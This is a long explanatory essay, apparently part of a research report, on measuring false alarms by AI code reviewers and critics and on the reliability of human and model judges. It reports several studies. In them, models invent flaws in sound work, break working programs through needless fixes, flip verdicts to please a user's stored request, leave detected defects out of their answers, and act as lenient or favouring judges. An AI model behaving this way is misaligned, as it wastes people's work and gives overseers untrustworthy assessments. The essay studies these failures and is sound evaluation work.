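The first row is a nitpick that takes five minutes to check and saves two, so even a critic that is certain should stay silent. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. In the last row, a flaw that could waste ten hours is worth mentioning even if the critic is very probably wrong.

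The formula's usefulness depends on the costs entered into it, and OpenAI doesn't publish the ones it uses. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance an "opinionated guess" and argue that users should be able to adjust it. The formula also values each comment separately, but the damage from false alarms can build up, since a developer who has dismissed nine comments may not read the tenth. Trębacz and colleagues accept lower recall to keep developers from abandoning the tool, but the formula accounts for this risk only if the cost of a false alarm includes the loss of trust.

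*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for security holes, strikes the opposite balance. It ranks tools by F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and also reports F2, which gives recall four times the weight, for projects with less at stake. By the same reasoning, a critic with an F3 of 0.5 should report anything with more than a 5% chance of being a real flaw, compared with 25% for an F1 of 0.5. The 5% threshold may suit a bank looking for ways an attacker could get in, but it would be a poor rule for comments on a colleague's draft.

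### Why training can tolerate more false alarms

OpenAI uses critics both to review code for people and to check a model's output during training, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that the two jobs need different critics. In training, automated checks reduce errors at scale, and no developer has to read each objection, so checking takes little effort. The checks can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring the author's intent. Over-sensitivity is acceptable because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms.

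A review tool for developers works with incomplete specifications and conventions that differ between projects, so what looks like a mistake may be deliberate. Each false alarm wastes a developer's time, and developers who find the tool too noisy will stop using it.

False alarms also cause harm in training, because a model learns to avoid whatever the checker flags, even when nothing was wrong. If a checker lowered the reward for every program without elaborate error handling, the model would learn to add it everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against a checker may write overly cautious or stylized code, which makes review more frustrating for people. Their argument supports weighting the errors differently in training, but not leaving false alarms unmeasured.

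OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes an evaluation of the code reviewer it built for people, and this evaluation avoids the main weakness of the CriticGPT results. Experienced engineers rated comments on recent open-source changes separately for correctness and importance. The specially trained reviewer, GPT-5-Codex, made fewer incorrect comments and fewer unimportant ones than GPT-5.

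### What users do with the comments

Once a critic is in use, its developers can count how often people act on its comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors at OpenAI made changes in response to 52.7% of comments from the company's automated code reviewer. The rate was 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

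The 52.7% rate of code changes is comfortably above the break-even point of 37.5% in the earlier example, but a change doesn't necessarily mean that the comment was right. Authors often had OpenAI's coding model make the change, and when a fix takes one click, people may accept nitpicks, or even false criticisms, that they would otherwise have argued with. The lower rate for machine-written code is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer might have made more mistakes on it or the people in charge of it might have paid less attention.

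The figure also depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The same tool could produce both this figure and OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's looks far worse. For example, out of 100 comments, authors might act on 53, mark one as wrong and ignore 46. The ignored ones could be nitpicks, false criticisms that nobody reported, or real flaws that the authors put off fixing.

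Results outside these companies look worse. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests created by AI coding agents. When only automated reviewers had commented, 45.2% of the pull requests were merged, compared with 68.4% when only people had. They also examined the 98 pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers and were closed without merging. In 59 of them (60.2%), no more than 30% of the comments were what they call signal.

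"Signal" here means that a comment contained keywords for serious matters, such as crashes, security, performance or hard-to-maintain code, not that a developer found it useful. The researchers checked the matches by hand, but the measure is mainly about a comment's topic. A correct report of a small bug could count as noise, as could a bug described in other words. Noise therefore includes nitpicks, false criticisms and some good advice.

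Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. Their data can't establish this, because they didn't calculate the same ratio for merged pull requests, which might have had just as much noise. Projects may also leave their least promising pull requests to automated reviewers. Some of these reviewers are conventional code scanners, so the results don't describe language models alone.

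They also cite an earlier large analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from automated reviewers. OpenAI's 52.7% is far above that range, so one company's acceptance rate is a poor guide to how other tools perform elsewhere.

DoorDash uses a two-by-two table to explain what acceptance rates leave out. An accepted comment counts as a true positive and a rejected one as a false positive. The cells for false negatives and true negatives stay empty, because nobody can accept or reject a comment the critic never made. The acceptance rate therefore can't measure how many flaws the critic missed or how often it correctly made no comment on sound code.

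Even the two cells that can be filled from acceptance data are unreliable. DoorDash asked the engineers who had written its test pull requests to label possible flaws. When it examined where their labels differed from an AI judge's, it found that the engineers had sometimes missed valid problems and sometimes accepted weak claims. In everyday work, engineers also reject sound comments because a release is urgent, the fix is too disruptive or another team owns the code. DashBench therefore includes pull requests with almost no real flaws, to test whether a reviewer stays quiet, and some that the company later had to reverse or repair, to test whether it catches serious mistakes.

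### True bugs that nobody fixes

A longer record of what people choose to fix gives a better idea of which flaws matter to them. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, along with 2,457 bugs already in those copies that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models searched the copies for bugs.

At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug on this list. But a panel of AI judges, which tried to reproduce each bug by running the code, confirmed about 85% of a sample of findings as real. In one of the researchers' own blind checks, their verdicts matched the panel's in 93% of the cases that both could decide.

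Part of the gap exists because maintainers hadn't finished fixing the bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect critic, one that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have only 26% to 47% of its findings on the 18-month list. But later fixes wouldn't close the gap, because at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs the models reported would still be unfixed after ten years.

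The models and the maintainers also concentrated on different kinds of bugs. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the models' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle input the program is supposed to support made up 8% of the models' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. The models did not favor the bugs that maintainers fixed early, which are probably the ones that troubled users most.

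A bug that nobody has fixed isn't necessarily a nitpick, because the maintainers may not know about it. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's (2026) public count of security holes found by Claude. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November 2026, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. To tell unwanted findings from unknown ones, benchmark designers would have to show maintainers a sample of the confirmed bugs and ask which they would have wanted to hear about.

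## How instructions change the number of false criticisms

A critic's error rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. The same model may approve a program when the prompt asks for a one-word verdict but reject it when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix. A benchmark score obtained with one prompt may therefore not hold for the same model under a different prompt.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

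Jin and Chen measured this effect on more than 700 short Python tasks from three existing test sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it, under three prompts:

- The first asked only for "yes" or "no".
- The second asked for a verdict and then a brief explanation.
- The third asked for a verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation and a corrected program.

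The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on the two larger sets.

| Critic | HumanEval: verdict | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
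| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. On the two sets together, it rejected 227 of 677 correct programs under the shortest prompt and 571 under the longest. The number of bugs it missed fell from 23 to almost none, so it falsely rejected about 15 more correct programs for each additional bug it caught. Greater strictness could not help much, because GPT-4o already caught more than 96% of the bugs when it gave only a verdict.

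Claude and Gemini changed the least, and some of their changes may be noise. Jin and Chen report results for the longest prompt again in a later experiment, and those false-alarm rates differ from the table's by up to 10 points. In the later results, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct HumanEval programs and 30.1% of the correct MBPP programs, slightly fewer than when it gave only a verdict. GPT-4o's later rates were 70.7% on HumanEval and 88.7% on MBPP, so noise can't explain its increase.

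Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts lead to more misjudgments, but their results are mixed. Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, hardly affected Gemini, and made Mistral more lenient on all three sets. Adding a request for a fix raised the false-alarm rate of every model except Llama. That request is therefore the more likely cause of the general pattern, perhaps because it implies that something needs fixing.

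Ambiguous requirements alone can't explain why the rejection rates rose, because the programs and requirements were the same under every prompt. Some of the rejections may still have been reasonable, since a short requirement can have more than one sensible reading.

### What the critics objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the critic gave. Nearly half (48.2%) were based on a supposed logic error or missing step, and the critic often gave no input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13.2% on a supposed boundary mistake, such as "<" instead of "≤", and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement.

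Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare. The longest prompt included an instruction to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which probably removed some nitpicks. Even so, in most of these rejections the critics claimed faults that the programs didn't have. Jin and Chen suggest making the critic cite the requirement that the code violates and give an input that produces the wrong output. They didn't test this, but it would at least make vague claims easy to check.

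Even when the critics rightly rejected a buggy program, their explanations were unreliable. Under the longest prompt, the critics described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and test set.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen built a filter that tests the critic's proposed fix. It runs the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

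| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Correct, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Correct, because the fix broke the program |
| Fails | Passes | Buggy |
| Fails | Fails | The critic judges again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, buggy |

The filter reduced the average false-alarm rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The share of missed bugs never rose by more than 2.5 points.

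These results overstate how much the filter would help in ordinary code review. A correct program should already pass the benchmark's tests, so anyone who has those tests could run them and ignore the critic. Without those tests, the filter would depend on GPT-4o's tests, and Jin and Chen don't report how well it works with those alone.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Mahmud found that asking for more reasoning can reduce false criticism. The usual prompt in *RTLReviewBench* had hardware critics give a verdict followed by a short reason. Mahmud changed it so that the reason came first and the critic had to trace the circuit's signals and timing step by step. To separate the effects of the two changes, Mahmud tested every combination of them on the three models that had gained the most from both together. Each cell below gives the share of bugs missed, then the false-alarm rate.

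| Order of the answer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, short reason | 1.8% / 58.8% | 2.6% / 53.5% | 3.5% / 38.6% |
| Verdict, step-by-step reason | 3.5% / 61.4% | 3.5% / 58.8% | 1.8% / 34.2% |
| Short reason, verdict | 10.5% / 33.3% | 13.2% / 23.7% | 2.6% / 27.2% |
| Step-by-step reason, verdict | 8.8% / 19.3% | 14.0% / 18.4% | 3.5% / 15.8% |

Moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 points on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning after the verdict lowered it by 1.3 points, but both changes together raised it by 13.2. The gains are probably smaller for most other models, because Mahmud chose these three models for their large improvement. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

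A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so reasoning that follows a verdict can't change it. In 15 responses, a critic gave its verdict, worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma, for instance, called a module correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR. When the reasoning came first, all 15 verdicts were right. Jin and Chen found that GPT-4o contradicted itself in a similar way 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its own explanation supported.

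All of Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, which explains why adding explanations didn't improve the verdict. The request for an explanation must still have affected the verdict and increased the false alarms, since the model reads the whole prompt before it answers. Output order doesn't explain the increase, because when Mahmud asked for longer reasoning after the verdict, the average false-alarm rate for the three models barely moved, from 50.3% to 51.5%.

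Neither of Mahmud's changes matches what Jin and Chen added. Mahmud's default prompt already asked for a reason, so there was no condition with one-word answers to compare it with, and every prompt told the critic not to repair the code. The order of explanation and verdict therefore resolves only part of the conflict. A better test would have critics judge Jin and Chen's programs by giving the explanation before the verdict, both with and without a request for a fix.

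The table also raises the question of whether reasoning first makes critics more accurate or merely more lenient, because the two GPT models missed more bugs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments, can help separate the two. It treats the critic as giving each item a suspicion score and flagging every item above some threshold. If the scores for flawed and sound items follow normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

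d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate to a position on the standard normal curve. A stricter or more lenient threshold changes both rates but not d′, which rises only if the critic gets better at telling flawed items from sound ones.

By this measure, changing the order alone lowered GPT-4.1 from about 1.9 to 1.7, left GPT-4.1 mini at about 1.8 and raised Gemma from 2.1 to 2.5. The two GPT models seem to have become more lenient without getting better at telling correct modules from buggy ones, though leniency alone was still useful for critics that had been rejecting more than half of the correct modules. Adding step-by-step reasoning brought the three values to 2.2, 2.0 and 2.8. These estimates are rough, because some of the detection rates depend on only two or three missed bugs.

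### Telling the critic to look for flaws

A small change in a prompt's wording can also change how readily a model reports a problem. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of code with security holes and 435 harmless counterparts. In one prompt, they asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and in another, to identify potential violations. The second prompt raised the detection rate by 19.6 percentage points on average and the false-alarm rate by 18.3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, false alarms rose more than detection (23.4 points against 16.9).

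Warning a critic about false alarms can reduce true criticism about as much as false criticism. Shahriar and colleagues compared a prompt that mentioned the delays false alarms cause with one that mentioned the damage from missed security holes. Under the warning about false alarms, the false-alarm rate was 26 points lower on average, but the detection rate was also 25 points lower.

These critics were already poor at the task. When the researchers changed only the description of the code's author, precision stayed between 49% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, since half the items are vulnerable. A critic that can barely tell vulnerable code from safe code can do little in response to a new instruction except flag more or fewer items. The trading auditor that Ulesov and colleagues gave the role of skeptical reviewer was much better at its task, and its false alarms rose by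 much less.

*SoundnessBench* (2026), in which models judge whether research proposals are methodologically sound, tests harshness more directly. Under an "aggressive" prompt, models rejected an average of 63.8% of the sound proposals. Human reviewers might have missed real flaws in some of these, so the researchers recalculated the rate using only proposals from papers that conferences had singled out for oral or spotlight status. The rate fell only to 61.3%, which suggests that mislabeled proposals weren't the main reason for the rejections. But conferences also choose such papers for their interest, so this check doesn't prove that every proposal was sound.

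A strict critic's extra objections can be correct. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reviewed proofs that annotators had marked correct but that deliberately strict checks had rejected. Most of the rejections by GPT-5 mini and stronger models identified real, critical errors, but many smaller models rejected large numbers of proofs without good reason.

Requests for candor can also affect later reviews. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a version of Claude Opus 4.7 with a memory reviewed a sound business argument. It claimed the argument was flawed when given each of ten stored notes based on a user's request for strict criticism, but did not do so in any of ten reviews without a note. It praised the argument for rejecting a false choice between keeping customers and winning new ones when it had no note, but called the same move a straw man when it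 had one. The example shows that a request for bluntness can reverse a judgment, though one argument isn't enough to establish a false-alarm rate.

A prompt that requires a critic to report at least one flaw leads to even more false criticisms. If an item is sound, the critic can comply only by inventing a flaw or calling something harmless a flaw. A critic that always complies will therefore have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

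Giving the critic permission to report nothing removes the pressure to find a fault, but the critic may still report false ones. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, told two small models that a program might or might not contain bugs and that they should answer "None" if it didn't. The models repeatedly reviewed and edited programs from coding contests, fixing one supposed bug at a time. In runs that started with a correct program, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke the program in 29.3% of the rounds that began with it working, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 42.4%. They repaired a broken program in only 6.2% and 4.1% of the rounds that began with one. The models must have criticized working programs at least as often as they broke them, because an unnecessary edit can also leave a program working.

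The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguished programs it judged buggy from those it judged correct. Suppressing this pattern stopped the edits, so every correct program stayed intact but every faulty one went unrepaired. Like the warning about false alarms, this reduced the number of criticisms without making the critic better at recognizing bugs.

Changing the procedure a critic follows may work better than changing the tone of its instructions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, an agent that had to re-examine a step before rejecting a proof accepted 8 of 11 valid proofs and found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid ones. Ordinary prompts produced pedantic objections to the valid proofs and missed the flaws in the invalid ones. The result is encouraging, but 21 proofs are too few to measure the agent's accuracy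 precisely.

Li and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified a defective question in their internal reasoning but left the problem out of their answers. An instruction to report such defects would address that failure directly. It could also improve detection without adding false criticism, though only a test that includes valid questions could confirm this.

### Training against sycophancy

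Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. Training against it could make a model point out more real flaws, invent more false ones, or both. No published study seems to have compared a model's false alarms on sound work before and after such training. The closest evidence comes from conversations in which a user proposes an answer or objects to the model's answer.

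*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers when users offered no evidence and when they offered good evidence. Methods that reduced unsupported changes often reduced justified ones too, even when the training also aimed to preserve justified changes. The two behaviors relied on overlapping parts of the network, which may be why they are hard to separate.

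An earlier study, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), tested whether models trained against sycophancy rejected true suggestions. The test used 1,000 questions that a model had first answered incorrectly, each followed by a user's hesitant suggestion of the right answer. After training with the study's proposed method, three models accepted 64.8%, 72.1% and 79.6% of these suggestions. According to the study, simply training models to be skeptical can make them reject accurate information.

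Rejecting a user's correct suggestion resembles false criticism, but the suggestion is usually an answer without supporting work, whereas a critic can check the steps of a proof or the lines of a program. Training might make a model distrust unsupported claims without changing how it judges work it can inspect.

Developers can try to prevent over-criticism by training on sound examples as well as flawed ones. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), the training data included users with both right and wrong opinions. The preferred response agreed with the right opinions and corrected the wrong ones, so the model couldn't do well by always disagreeing. Training only on wrong opinions would have the same weakness as a benchmark that contains only flawed work.

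*ReCrit* (2026) builds a similar safeguard into its reward for training critics on scientific questions. It distinguishes four outcomes, based on whether the model's answer was right before and after the critique, so correcting a wrong answer and making a right one wrong count separately. But like *RealCritic*'s score, a reward based on these outcomes doesn't penalize a false objection that leaves a right answer unchanged.

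### Testing a critic under several prompts

A benchmark can measure these effects by running the same sound and flawed items under several prompts:

1. Write a neutral prompt that says the work may be sound and gives the critic an exact phrase for reporting no flaws. Keep that option in every other version.
2. Add a candid version and a strict one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a suitable candid instruction, which asks for "useful disagreement over user approval". *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) has a strict one for proofs, which tells the grader to demand justification for every non-trivial claim and not to fill in gaps.
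3. Add a version that warns about the cost of false criticism, to see whether it also suppresses true criticism.
4. Ask for the reasoning before the verdict in all versions. Test the opposite order, and any request for a fix, as separate conditions.
5. Write each instruction in at least two ways and run the neutral prompt twice. The difference between the two neutral runs indicates how much of any other difference could be noise.
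6. Start a new conversation for every item, with no stored memory of the user's preferences.
7. Have people check a sample of the flags on sound items under each prompt, since a stricter critic may find flaws that the answer key lacks.
8. For each prompt, report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, along with the number of false flags per item. As *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found with a longer prompt, the share of flags that are false can rise while their number falls.

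Suppose a candid prompt raises a critic's detection rate from 70% to 80% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The critic finds more flaws, but d′ falls slightly, from 1.8 to 1.7. If 5% of items are flawed, precision falls from 27% to 17%. A benchmark that averaged results across the two prompts would not show these changes.

The same procedure could test training meant to reduce sycophancy. The developer would run every prompt before and after training. If the trained model has the same two error rates under the neutral prompt as the original model had under the strict prompt, the training has probably done no more than a strict instruction would. If detection rises while false alarms stay the same, the model has become more candid.

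## How reliable human and model judges of critiques are

A written critique needs a human or model judge. The judge may have to decide whether a criticism matches a known flaw, whether a criticism that matches no known flaw is correct, and whether a correct criticism matters.

A comment that Pereira and colleagues reproduce from CR-Bench shows why each decision is harder than the one before. The Django code change under review contains a bug that can cause a crash when someone removes a database index. The critic instead warned that some of the new code wouldn't run on Python versions older than 2.7. Anyone who reads the warning next to a description of the bug can tell that they concern different problems. To decide whether the warning is true, a judge has to read the code and know which Python versions can run it. To decide whether it matters, the judge also has to know whether Django still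 supported those versions. The human label was "noise".

### How often people agree

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of human judgments. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. The two agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases, and on its significance (significant, marginally significant or not significant) in 59.9%.

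The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the scientists considered most of the criticisms correct. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The scientists' agreement on correctness was only 0.28. The published figures imply that they called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect, so random answers in those proportions would agree 80% of the time. The figures also imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about 36% of the time, which is the figure that matters most for measuring false criticism. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since a criticism also had to be clearly stated to count as correct.

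Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided labels. AC1 was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, but kappa was about the same for both (0.28 and 0.31), so it is unclear whether significance is harder to judge.

The scientists' comments are stronger evidence that judging a critique can require knowledge of the paper's field. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper left out details needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because the researchers keep such material inside CERN and nobody expects them to publish it. A judge from another field could confirm the omission without knowing that it was normal. Ignorance of a field's norms was the most common weakness the scientists noted in AI reviews, with 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses.

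Agreement among programmers isn't clearly better. For Pereira and colleagues, two software engineers and a technical director each labeled the same 60 GPT-5.2 comments as bug hits, valid suggestions or noise. Depending on the pair, they chose the same label for 48% to 75% of the comments, and these figures aren't corrected for chance agreement.

People agree more about critiques when they have a known flaw to look for. McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors who rated CriticGPT's critiques agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught a specified bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or missed serious problems. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. Critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code performed much worse, which the researchers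 attribute to the less consistent ratings.

### How closely model judges match people

Pereira and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels with those of the three developers. Claude matched the majority label on 43 of the 60 comments, or 71.7%. With so few comments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 82%. On the other 17 comments, none of the developers had chosen Claude's label.

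They conclude that Claude is a justified substitute for one of the three expert developers, but this conclusion depends on how much allowance they make for its lower cost. Their test leaves out each developer in turn and compares how well Claude and that developer agree with the other two, allowing Claude to fall short by a set margin. Claude could replace none of the developers with a margin of 0.1, two with 0.3, and all three with 0.5.

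A judge's reliability also depends on the question it is asked. *From Static to Dynamic* describes a preliminary study for MCR-Bench in which four senior developers checked a tenth of the models' review comments to see which known defects the models had found. The researchers then compared several automatic scores with the developers' results using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

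| Automatic score | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| Word overlap with the reference comment | 0.21–0.27 |
| Model judge rates the comment's quality | 0.55–0.60 |
| Model judge decides whether the comment found a known defect | 0.67–0.73 |

The comparison favors the last method, because in it the model answers the same question the developers did. A quality score could differ from the developers' count and still measure quality reasonably well. But the result supports using narrow questions when a benchmark tests whether a critic found a particular flaw. It provides no evidence about how well the judges handle unmatched flags.

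CR-Bench's three judges disagreed widely on those flags, even when they had the same comments and instructions. The table shows the share of each critic's comments that each judge considered useful.

| Critic | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 95.5% | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 97.5% | 78.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 98.1% | 77.7% | 58.1% |

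Reflexion helped under every judge, but DeepSeek found 14 times as much noise in the single-pass comments as GPT-5.4 did. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend comparing critics only under the same judge. The ranking can still change with the choice of judge, since Claude scored GPT-5-mini with Reflexion slightly ahead of Gemini Code Assist, while DeepSeek scored it 16 points behind.

### How judge errors distort precision

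Suppose a critic raises 100 flags, of which 60 are true. The judge accepts 95% of true flags and 30% of false ones, so it accepts 57 true flags and 12 false ones. The critic's reported precision is 69%, although its real precision is 60%. In general, if *p* is the real precision, *a* the share of true flags that the judge accepts and *b* the share of false flags that it accepts,

reported precision = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

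With the same judge, a critic with a real precision of 90% would score 88.5%. The two critics differ by 30 points in real precision but only 19.5 points in score, because the judge's errors multiply every difference by *a* − *b*, here 0.65. A critic whose flags were all false would still score 30%.

Real judges can be much more lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges could see the program, the task, the test results and a proposed fix. Most of them accepted more than 96% of the feedback that people had labeled valid, but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges. If a judge accepted 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, critics with real precisions of 60%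 and 90% would appear to have precisions of 88% and 94%.

A judge this lenient can still have high accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted all of it would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones show signs of the same problem. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which a model rates criticisms in place of the scientists. One candidate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the scientists' verdicts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists matched each other. But if the scientists called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect, a judge that called every criticism correct would have matched them about 89% of the time.

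The table compares the benchmark's precision scores with the scientists' ratings for the same three critics. A criticism counts only if it is correct, significant and well supported.

| Critic | Precision, rated by scientists | Precision, rated by a model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The scientists rated reviews of 82 papers and the benchmark covers 78, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, GPT-5.2's precision is 29 points higher in the benchmark than in the scientists' ratings, while Gemini's is only 3 points higher. A judge with the same error rates for every critic could only shrink the gap between two critics, but the gap between these two grew from 10 points to 36. Unless the reviews changed a lot, the judge must have been more lenient toward some critics than others.

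### Correcting for a judge's errors

If people label a sample of flags, a benchmark can estimate *a* and *b* and solve the earlier equation for the real precision:

*p* = (reported precision − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

In the example, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.60. Epidemiologists call this calculation the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

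Kim and colleagues applied the correction to a model that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. On 164 pairs labeled by people, the model correctly identified 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching pairs. After the correction, they estimated that only 3.4% of pairs of criticisms from two human reviewers matched. At these rates, the model would have reported matches in about 6% of pairs, and about half of those matches would have been wrong. Matching is the easiest of the three decisions, but the matches a model reports can still be mostly wrong when real matches are rare.

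The correction works poorly for a very lenient judge. If *a* is 0.96 and *b* is 0.75, the formula divides by their difference, 0.21, which magnifies any error in the reported precision nearly fivefold. Estimating *b* also takes many human labels. About 80 false flags are enough to measure a rate of 30% to within 10 points, but if only 7.5% of flags are false, people would have to label more than 1,000 flags to find 80 false ones.

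Jain and colleagues reduce the labeling needed for each new critic by estimating all the critics' precisions and the judges' error rates together. Human labels for some of the critics keep the judges' shared leniency from biasing the estimates. With labels for five critics, the method estimated the sixth critic's precision to within 1.2 points on average. Without labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points.

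Both methods assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every critic, but the figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini suggest this may be wrong. Jain and colleagues tested their method on six critics with similar precisions, from 86.5% to 95.4%, so it might do worse on a critic whose flags are often false.

### Judges that share the critic's mistakes

A judge may favor critiques that resemble its own writing. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model scored model-written feedback higher than human raters did and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than they did.

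People do something similar. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors usually rated their own critiques more highly than independent raters did.

Choosing a judge from a different company may not solve this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links the preference partly to how familiar a text seems to the judge, not only to whether the same model family wrote it.

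A judge can also accept a false criticism because it makes the same error as the critic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If a critic and a judge both get a theorem wrong in the same way, for example, the judge will confirm the critic's false objection.

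AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter, which makes any two of their criticisms more likely to match. Many of the shared criticisms were correct, but because models overlap more, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between people.

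CR-Bench has a possible bias of this kind, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the descriptions of the known bugs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether comments matched them. But it shows no clear sign of judges favoring critics from their own company. Of the judges, GPT-5.4 gave the highest usefulness scores to all nine critics, including three from Google, so general leniency explains its scores better than favoritism does. To test for favoritism, a benchmark could have people label flags from several critics and check whether each judge accepts more false flags from critics in its own family.

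### Reference flaws, panels and executed checks

Giving judges a reference flaw makes them more consistent, as it did for CriticGPT's raters and for the panel of models that judged reviews of preprints. But it only helps them decide whether a critique matches that flaw. Sound items have no reference flaw, so judges get no such help with flags raised on those items, which are the flags that most need checking for false criticism.

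Combining judges into a panel helps less than one might expect. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their 14 judges, the panel rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges considered invalid raised this share to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

The second rule accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments, but it still estimated each critic's precision to within 2.8 points because it also wrongly rejected a roughly equal number of valid ones. At the same error rates, a critic with a real precision of 60% would get an estimate of 85%. Using judge models from different developers can reduce the biases of single judges, but it can't remove errors that all the judges make.

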